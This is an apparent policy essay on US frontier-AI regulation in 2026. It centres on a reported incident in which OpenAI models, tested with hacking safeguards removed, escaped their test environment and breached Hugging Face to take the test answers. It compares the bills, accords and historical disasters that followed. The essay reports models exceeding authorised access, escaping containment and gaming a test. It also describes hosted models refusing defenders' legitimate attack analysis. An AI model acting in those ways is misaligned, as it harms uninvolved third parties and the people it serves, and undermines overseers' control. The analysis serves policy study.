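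The CSIS analysts doubted that the early-access provisions would change what companies do. Participation is voluntary, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. The analysts thought the order mostly extended that practice to more agencies. Their argument is convincing for those five companies, though the order might still help by bringing in the NSA, whose staff know more about hacking than most civilian officials do.

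The order would have changed almost nothing about the release of Mythos. Anthropic had already told officials about the model and given defenders access first, and it waited nine weeks after the announcement before releasing a version to the public, about twice the order's 30 days. The rule would matter more for a developer that wanted to release a similar model immediately, but that developer could decline to take part. The Brennan Center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ended while officials and the company still disagreed about the danger. Formally, the company could release the model, although the June export controls gave it reason to fear the consequences.

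The clearinghouse fits the problem better. As the Stimson Center noted, finding a flaw does not repair it, and software maintainers often can't keep up with the reports they already receive. If an AI model produces thousands more, someone has to remove duplicates and decide which flaws are urgent. But the Treasury has less experience with this work than the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that normally coordinates it. The administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed reducing its budget by another $700 million. Reversing those cuts would probably do more to get repairs installed than a longer review of each new model.

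The order also covers only hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a few weeks' notice may be enough to fix a browser, but not to develop a vaccine against a pathogen designed with AI. The access period is tied to release, so it offers little protection while a company is still testing a model or using it internally, as OpenAI's breach of another AI company, Hugging Face, showed in July.

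In its letter of 11 May, Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed closing part of that gap with a duty to report serious incidents, whether or not a company had released the model involved. The letter cited Bloomberg's report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos in April, two weeks after Anthropic restricted it. Under such a duty, officials would have learned promptly that the restriction had failed, though it would not have kept those users out. It would also have burdened developers much less than a 90-day wait, but the June order did not include it.

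## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Within about a week, members of Congress, lawyers, a former OpenAI board member and the head of Hugging Face had responded to the breach by recommending several different remedies. Most of them had wanted something similar to what they recommended before July.

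### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack and had accessed some internal datasets and several of Hugging Face's credentials. It found no sign that the attacker had altered the company's public models and datasets. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible.

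On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release on 9 July. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. OpenAI had removed safeguards that normally block hacking so that it could measure the most the models could do. It had placed the models in a test environment without direct internet access, but they got out and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

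OpenAI had asked the models to solve hacking problems, and they did so by means that nobody had authorised, against a company that had nothing to do with the test. Although the models had not invented the goal themselves, the breach is no less worrying for other companies, since developers run such tests routinely.

The breach met Birkland's definition of a focusing event more fully than the Mythos announcement in April, because it had an actual victim and most officials learned who was responsible when the public did. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that some security specialists had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". But the breach did modest damage and hurt nobody, and it was alarming mainly for what it suggested about later models.

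People also disagreed about what had failed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune that society does not know how to build such agents safely. Jake Williams, a security researcher, strongly suspected that OpenAI had secured its laboratory badly. If he was right, ordinary security rules might be enough, whereas the models' escape from a well-secured laboratory would be better evidence of a new kind of danger.

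### Two bills written before OpenAI's disclosure

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said on 22 July that the breach showed the need to fund CAISI properly. *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body* (Whitford, 2026) also quoted a White House official who agreed that the team could "certainly benefit" from more resources but added that hiring was difficult. A larger budget might therefore take time to produce more testing.

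Obernolte's position had not changed. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already written a broad discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft included a longstanding bipartisan proposal to establish CAISI in law. Before the breach, Transformer had covered the draft under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

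On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would give larger developers more duties than smaller ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk among these duties. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is timestamped 10:56 on the morning after OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters had almost no time to learn from the breach.

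Another bill introduced that day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days before OpenAI's. Its sponsors were Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had called for a federal AI agency in January 2023, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

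The sponsors nonetheless presented the bill as an answer to the breach. Rep. Ted Lieu's office claimed in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the breach and the hacking abilities that had led the government to restrict Anthropic's models in June. This is a clear example of what Kingdon called coupling. In the same press release, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". OpenAI had disclosed the breach two days earlier, so he may have drafted the statement before the disclosure.

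The bill would require large AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most expensive models. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and to models whose training used more than $100 million of computing. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to a federal appeals court, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

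The bill might not cover the breach, because its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when the breach happened. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the exclusion stopped applying once the models left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" in the same way, so OpenAI could claim that exclusion instead.

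Excluding tests is reasonable because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and they might test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. The bill could exclude a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment, which would still protect this research.

Even with that change, a kill switch works only if someone knows the model is misbehaving. OpenAI could already switch off its own models, and it deactivated the prototype without a government order. The bill's duty to report an incident within 15 days might not have sped up public disclosure either, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

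### Casar's call for mandatory testing and disclosure

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the breach "extremely alarming". He asked for regular mandatory testing by independent bodies, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Casar had already been vocal in calling for AI regulation, according to Kahn and Forlini, but after the breach he came to support much stronger measures. By September he had agreed to sponsor the House version of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. No other interpretation of the breach changed as much, although seven weeks of other AI news may have influenced him too.

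Mandatory testing alone is an awkward remedy for harm that occurred during a test, because more tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off would create more opportunities for a model to escape. Obernolte's proposal has the same problem, since a better-funded CAISI would run more of these tests itself. These objections don't rule out either proposal, but both need rules on how to contain a model during testing.

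Casar's demand for disclosure fits better. For several days Hugging Face investigated an attack without knowing who had launched it or whether the attacker would return. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its own side, and a prompt warning to possible victims could have shortened that period.

### The gap in existing policy

Helen Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In Fortune, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) argued that policymakers focus on the wrong moment, a model's release, while companies make extensive use of newer and more capable models that the public has never seen. The White House's pre-release tests would not have covered that use, and no policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell the government about the breach.

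She first proposes that developers regularly run their existing pre-release tests, perhaps every quarter, on their best internal model. In the longer term, she suggests borrowing from other industries. Bank regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks, and biology laboratories must use stronger containment for more dangerous organisms. The laboratory comparison suits the breach especially well because it concerns how to do risky research safely.

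Toner had told a Senate committee in September 2024 that people in Washington found it hard to grasp what the leading AI companies were trying to build, and had recommended more transparency and outside audits. The breach gave her a specific example and led her to put more emphasis on companies' internal use of their models, but her general view stayed the same. Apollo Research had already described the gap in April 2025, in a long paper on governing models used inside companies.

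Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably had not obliged OpenAI to report the breach. All three states define a reportable incident in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, in some cases more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to produce deception, but only if the incident shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

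A company may have to investigate for weeks to learn whether its model was deceptive or what the incident implies about the risk of catastrophe. The lawyers object that the state laws don't require a report until the company knows these things, even though reports are meant to help people find them out. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a security failure. The breach meets all three criteria.

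A broader reporting duty would produce more paperwork and could discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest confidential reports and minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking for problems. A company in an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want officials to be able to ask follow-up questions, because the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

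Incident reporting was an established idea before July, as the state laws and Moran's June bill show. It is less clear whether the two lawyers already wanted this broader version. They criticize the laws because the laws might not cover this breach, so the breach at least strengthened their argument. Obernolte and the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, could have made the same arguments a month earlier.

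### Open models for defenders

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, because records of an attack contain the same material an attacker would use. Few legislators mentioned this problem. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. With its help, they reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

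Hugging Face's first public lesson was that defenders should choose and check such a model before they need one. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Clem Delangue, its chief executive, went further, telling Fortune that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also quoted his call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

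Delangue described this as a long-held belief, and he had defended open AI to a House committee in June 2023. His company's business also depends on open models. Even so, the breach did not make him want tighter restrictions, and his staff had first-hand experience of the problem he described.

His remedy would help companies respond to an attack, but it would not have prevented this one. It could also give attackers the same tools, and no government can shut down every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. A developer could instead verify defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the breach. This would avoid some refusals, but a victim would still have to send sensitive records, possibly including stolen passwords, to another company during an attack.

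Two researchers interviewed by Kahn and Forlini drew different conclusions from this difficulty. Andrew Lohn, at Toner's Georgetown center, wanted American policy to support open models that could compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models, and argued that governments would then have to provide more of the defence. "Disarming people creates an obligation to defend them," he said. For a small company without Hugging Face's expertise, government help might be more useful than permission to run a large model.

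### From the August amendment to the December accord

The White House responded cautiously at first. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Lieu kept using new incidents to promote his bill. He argued on 6 August, in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), that advanced models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks of other companies.

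By 24 August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, was seeking to add language on containing models. He hoped a committee would consider the bill in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, linked the request directly to the breach. His request is better evidence of learning than the bills of 23 July, because he identified a gap in a bill he had already sponsored.

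Senators from both parties were also negotiating a bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it the following week. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws.

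On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). They also insisted that states remain free to set stricter rules. Federal preemption of state law, which had held up oil spill legislation for much of fourteen years, was again in dispute.

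On the day of the letter, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. Two weeks later, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), they doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

OpenAI also asked for mandatory federal rules in September. The company had already proposed compulsory federal testing in June, so this was less of a change in position than it might seem, though the breach may have made the request more urgent.

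The administration still preferred voluntary commitments. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the administration's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan centered on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the plan as a continuation of self-regulation.

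On 3 December the leaders of the SI Force, the administration's AI task force, met the companies and agreed on dates for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX among the participants in place of xAI. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards.

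These short deadlines are an advantage over legislation. But hiring an auditor does not complete an audit, and the accord is not legally binding. Auditors may also hesitate to report bad news if their clients can dismiss them. The arrangement would be more credible if the companies gave their auditors access to internal models and let them report serious problems directly to the government.

### The bills of December

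By early December, legislators had three detailed bills on frontier models besides the Kill Switch Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer's weekly newsletter. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the Senate's September draft.

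Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would be less prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to check models. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally signed on to the new version.

The SAFE AI Act began as an outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) called it sweeping, and the discussion draft that followed fits that description. Much like the bank examiners Toner had mentioned in July, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they would test models before both internal and external deployment. Developers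 would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grew and to keep people in charge of its research.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. SAFE was also the only one with formal sponsors from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican sponsor.

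Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the new Congress began in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### How much of this the breach caused

The breach was only one of several shocks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Fortune the day after OpenAI's disclosure that the breach on its own might not lead to regulation. He thought American officials would consider it alongside Mythos, which had alarmed them a few months earlier. The White House had already become more assertive in June, and Lieu and Moran's bill already existed.

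The events of September are even harder to separate. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who said he had done three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. Both cited Hugging Face, but OpenAI had disclosed the breach seven weeks earlier. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that lawmakers also appeared to be responding to Coxon. Sanders announced the superintelligence ban the same week. ARI and its allies likewise cited several incidents and whistleblowers.

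In October OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain computational problems. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in their field. People who had never worried about a hacked company could now see how quickly AI was overtaking experts. Democrats also won both houses of Congress that month, which changed whose bills had a chance of passing.

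SAFE's provisions give some indication of which events mattered to its supporters. Liability to third parties and checks on internal models address the harm to Hugging Face. Limits on how fast a company may improve its models are closer to the concerns raised by the mathematical results and by AI doing AI research, since the breach would have been just as unauthorised if the models had improved slowly. This is only an inference from the text, and people had proposed both kinds of rule before 2026.

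The breach's influence is clearest where someone changed a proposal soon afterwards and cited the breach as the reason, as with Subramanyam's containment language. Its influence on the July bills is less clear because their main provisions predated it. By December, too many other events had occurred to attribute the strength of the new bills to the breach.

### Which measures cover a model used only inside a company

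A pre-release review would not have covered the prototype that helped to attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in the public version. A useful rule therefore has to cover what a company does with a model internally.

| Measure | Would it have covered the test in July? | Most relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
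| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful, because it excludes structured testing | Ability to shut a model down |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Perhaps. It covers development, but a sponsor found its rules on containment inadequate | Audits and incident reports |
| MONITOR Act | Not through its licence, which applies before release | Approval by the government |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes for internal deployment, less clearly for earlier tests | Evaluators inside companies, and liability |
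| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if its pause had stopped development of the models | Pause until a regulator sets rules |
| Joint Commitment | Probably, but companies can ignore it | Internal controls and outside audits |

SAFE comes closest to closing the gap that Toner described. Its main check would be to require tests before a company deploys a model internally, but the models attacked Hugging Face during such a test. Government evaluators would probably want to remove a model's safeguards too, for the same reason OpenAI did, and they could cause a similar breach unless they contained the model better than OpenAI had.

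Liability would apply however the company described its work at the time. Hugging Face could have sought compensation for rebuilding its systems, and OpenAI would have had a financial reason to spend more on containment beforehand. Liability is less useful if the harm is too large for a company to pay for, or if a victim can't find out whose model was responsible, which is a reason to combine it with the incident reporting that Arnold and Llerena recommend.

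Sanders and Casar's ban would have prevented the breach most reliably, if it had come into force early enough to stop OpenAI from developing the models. It would also have stopped a lot of research that harmed nobody, including work on defending against hackers. People who think the next loss of control could be catastrophic may accept that tradeoff, but the damage to Hugging Face alone does not justify the ban.

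A narrower rule on dangerous tests would fit this breach better. Before removing a model's safeguards, a company would have to show that it had isolated the model, that someone was watching the test continuously and could stop it, and that it could quickly warn anyone the model reached. The required protection could increase with the model's abilities, as laboratory protections increase with the danger of the pathogens being handled. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter controls it adopted after the breach were slowing its research. That is a real drawback, but it affects the company that chose to run the test, whereas Hugging Face bore much of the harm from weak containment in July.

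## Whether good rules need a disaster first

Too many events preceded the frontier AI bills of late 2026 to isolate the effect of any one. Mass shootings in the United States are better for measuring how a shock affects lawmaking, because there have been enough, in enough states, to compare legislatures in states that had just had one with those in states that had not.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

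*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 169 mass shootings from 1989 to 2014, and the 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws that state legislatures produced over almost the same period. Each shooting killed at least four people, including at least three who were not the killer's relatives or partners. The paper excludes shootings connected to gangs, drugs or other crime.

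Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. In simplified form:

expected bills = state's usual number × national trend × effect of a shooting in the previous year

The researchers estimated the last factor at 1.15, an increase of 15 percent. The average state considered about 16 gun bills a year, so a shooting added two or three. The comparison is fair only if shootings occur more or less at random across states. Of the 32 variables they tried, only unemployment predicted where shootings happened, and they adjusted for it. When they assigned imaginary shootings to states at random, the effect disappeared.

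Mass shootings caused about 0.13 percent of gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, each of those deaths influenced the number of bills as much as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

Although legislators introduced more bills after a shooting, Luca and colleagues found no significant rise in laws that tightened gun restrictions, whichever party controlled the legislature. The number of new laws that loosened restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a shooting where Republicans were in control, and did not change significantly where Democrats were. That increase was from a small base, since the laws they could classify came to only about one per state per year, counting both directions together.

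One event can support opposite remedies. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in 2018, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle. The next year it allowed more teachers to carry guns, which one supporter said "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Which remedy seems natural depends on whether people see the problem as a teenager being able to buy a rifle or as nobody at the school being able to shoot back.

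Voters near mass shootings did not necessarily want looser laws. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings lowered the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred. But one county is a small part of a state, and supporters of gun rights were better organised and more likely to write to politicians or donate money. Republican legislators may also have preferred looser laws themselves. Luca and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

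The study's failure to find stricter laws after shootings is weaker evidence than its finding about looser ones. The people hired to classify the laws disagreed about almost half of them, and only 37 percent were usable in that part of the analysis. Shootings with ten or more deaths seemed to lead to stricter laws under both parties, but this result rests on 11 observations. The method also can't detect a response that occurs in every state at once.

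The parties are less firmly divided over AI than over guns, so it is harder to predict a shock's effect from who is in power. The breach of Hugging Face moved Greg Casar towards a ban on superintelligent AI, while the company's chief executive wanted defenders to have wider access to AI. How well advocates are organised may matter more when positions are less fixed. Christopher Poliquin, who co-wrote the gun study, told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control advocates had since become better organised, and he expected them to have specific policies ready each time the issue made news.

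### Five disasters outside AI

International rules are harder to win than state laws, because a government can refuse to sign. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that competition between the United States and China has made binding global rules on AI close to impossible, but that a crisis could change this if governments prepare for it. Its three main cases are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack and COVID-19. It also cites the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union, which is useful to compare with the earlier accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

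| Event | Who suffered | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mainly one American region, which had a fright but very little radiation | A national regulator | American safety reforms and an industry inspection body, but no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet citizens and much of Europe | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Two treaties within five months |
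| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter capital rules for banks and a new international board to monitor risks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Owners of more than 200,000 computers, including British hospitals | A new British cyber security centre, but no international body in charge | British reforms and few international rules |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Every major power, with more than 7 million recorded deaths | A World Health Organization without enforcement powers | A weak pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States |

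Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when people agree on what went wrong, the harm reaches all the major powers, experts in the field already have authority, and an existing institution can coordinate the response. Investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one reactor, whereas governments still dispute where COVID-19 came from. The cause of an AI failure could easily be disputed too, with the developer blaming a customer and the customer blaming a hacker.

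Chernobyl suggests a fifth condition, that someone has already drafted a remedy. The Soviet government kept quiet about the explosion, and the outside world learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. The treaties that followed oblige countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and to help one another afterwards. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had texts to work from. The treaties were a good remedy for the secrecy, because an early warning would have let neighbouring countries protect people sooner. They would not have prevented the explosion, and countries did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

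These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Chernobyl produced treaties although it did not harm all the major powers equally, while COVID-19 harmed them all and produced much less. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was still in place, yet governments agreed only on a voluntary plan. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, but the table has only five cases, which researchers chose because they were well known and had different outcomes. Several other patterns could fit those cases equally well. Chatham House warns that its chapter is not a comprehensive review of crises.

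Its practical advice depends less on the exact conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and set up direct lines between rival governments. Chatham House cites the agreement to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, warming gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted it in 2016. Drafting early costs little compared with a crisis and gives critics time to examine the text.

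Emergency powers need more caution. Chatham House attributes the speed of the 2008 response partly to concentrated authority, but it also found that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. Some people who can delay a decision have a selfish interest in blocking it, but others have noticed a mistake.

### California's two bills

California passed two bills on frontier models without a disaster. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill's co-sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and an economic justice organisation. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement nine months earlier. But Nathan Calvin, who worked for its lobbying arm, told KQED that people could support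 the bill without believing in an AI that "wakes up and kills everyone". He cited the risks of attacks on infrastructure and help with biological weapons.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter from opponents, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and argued that no developer could fully control what customers did. That is a fair objection to making developers answer for every misuse, but the bill required reasonable care and covered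 only catastrophic harms.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he complained that the bill regulated large models even when they did harmless work and ignored small ones in dangerous settings. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him agreeing that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe". He wrote that the state must adopt safety protocols, but that any solution should follow an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The blogger Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill's main effect would have been to make developers write, publish and obey such protocols. Newsom's point about size is a good one for software that screens patients or job applicants, but it is weaker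 for the dangers the bill addressed, because the largest models were likely to acquire the dangerous abilities first.

Newsom asked three academics to lead a study, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), did not support or oppose any bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents.

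The report also answered the objection that nobody had yet observed a catastrophe. It accepted simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It then described evidence that had emerged since the veto, most of it from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

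Wiener had meanwhile introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. In July 2025 he added provisions based on the report, as Encode AI (2025) announced. The group, formerly Encode Justice, again co-sponsored the bill. His office presented it as turning promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made into law. Even so, Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest companies spent millions on a last attempt to stop it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

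| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
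| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

The bill had changed more than Newsom's position had. In 2024 he had asked for safety protocols and an expert study, and by 2025 he had both. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) also cited Congress's failure to act. It quoted Li and the report's other two leaders, who welcomed the law as a move towards their principle of "trust but verify". Li may not have reversed her view, since SB 53 left out the heaviest duties in SB 1047. If anyone did change their mind, the most likely reason is the growing evidence about what models could do, but no official gave it as the reason for abandoning an earlier position.

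### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law took a similar course. Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member who had worked at the software company Palantir, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed the RAISE Act in early 2025. The version the legislature passed that June would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language from SB 53. Lima-Strong (2025) had suggested in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that the California law might become a template for other states.

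New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers, but it dropped the ban on dangerous releases. Both states enacted a duty to disclose but not a strong duty to prevent harm.

Both laws also have a gap that their drafters may not have noticed until something went wrong. SB 53 requires a company's safety plan to cover its internal use of frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Yet the states' definitions of an incident were so narrow that they arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the July 2026 breach. A law passed in calm conditions can rest on careful study and still fail to cover the first real case, which is a reason to revise such laws after incidents. SB 53 provides for annual recommendations on how to update the law.

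### The argument over waiting

People who expect strong rules only after a serious accident usually argue from incentives. A government that restricts its own AI companies faces the drawbacks immediately, while other countries share the benefit. California gives this view some support, since the weaker bill became law and the stronger one, SB 1047, did not. But SB 1047 had passed both chambers and needed only Governor Newsom's signature, so another governor might have made it law without any disaster.

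Accidents can also lead officials to punish the culprit without fixing the cause. Bommasani and colleagues describe the first major computer worm, which a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. He seems to have only wanted to count the machines on the internet, but his program copied itself out of control and reached 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about poor security since at least 1976. The government prosecuted Morris under an existing law, but the weaknesses remained. Wilkinson and colleagues see an opportunity in crises, but they also warn that rules made without preparation may be "badly designed and prone to failure". The export controls that switched off Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a small example from AI.

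A third group thinks that a warning without deaths can be enough. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible, although nobody could identify a death the hole had caused. Scientists had predicted the damage since 1974, diplomats had already negotiated a framework treaty, and the chemical company DuPont came to support controls once it expected to sell substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for a frontier model, so they have less reason than DuPont did to start supporting controls.

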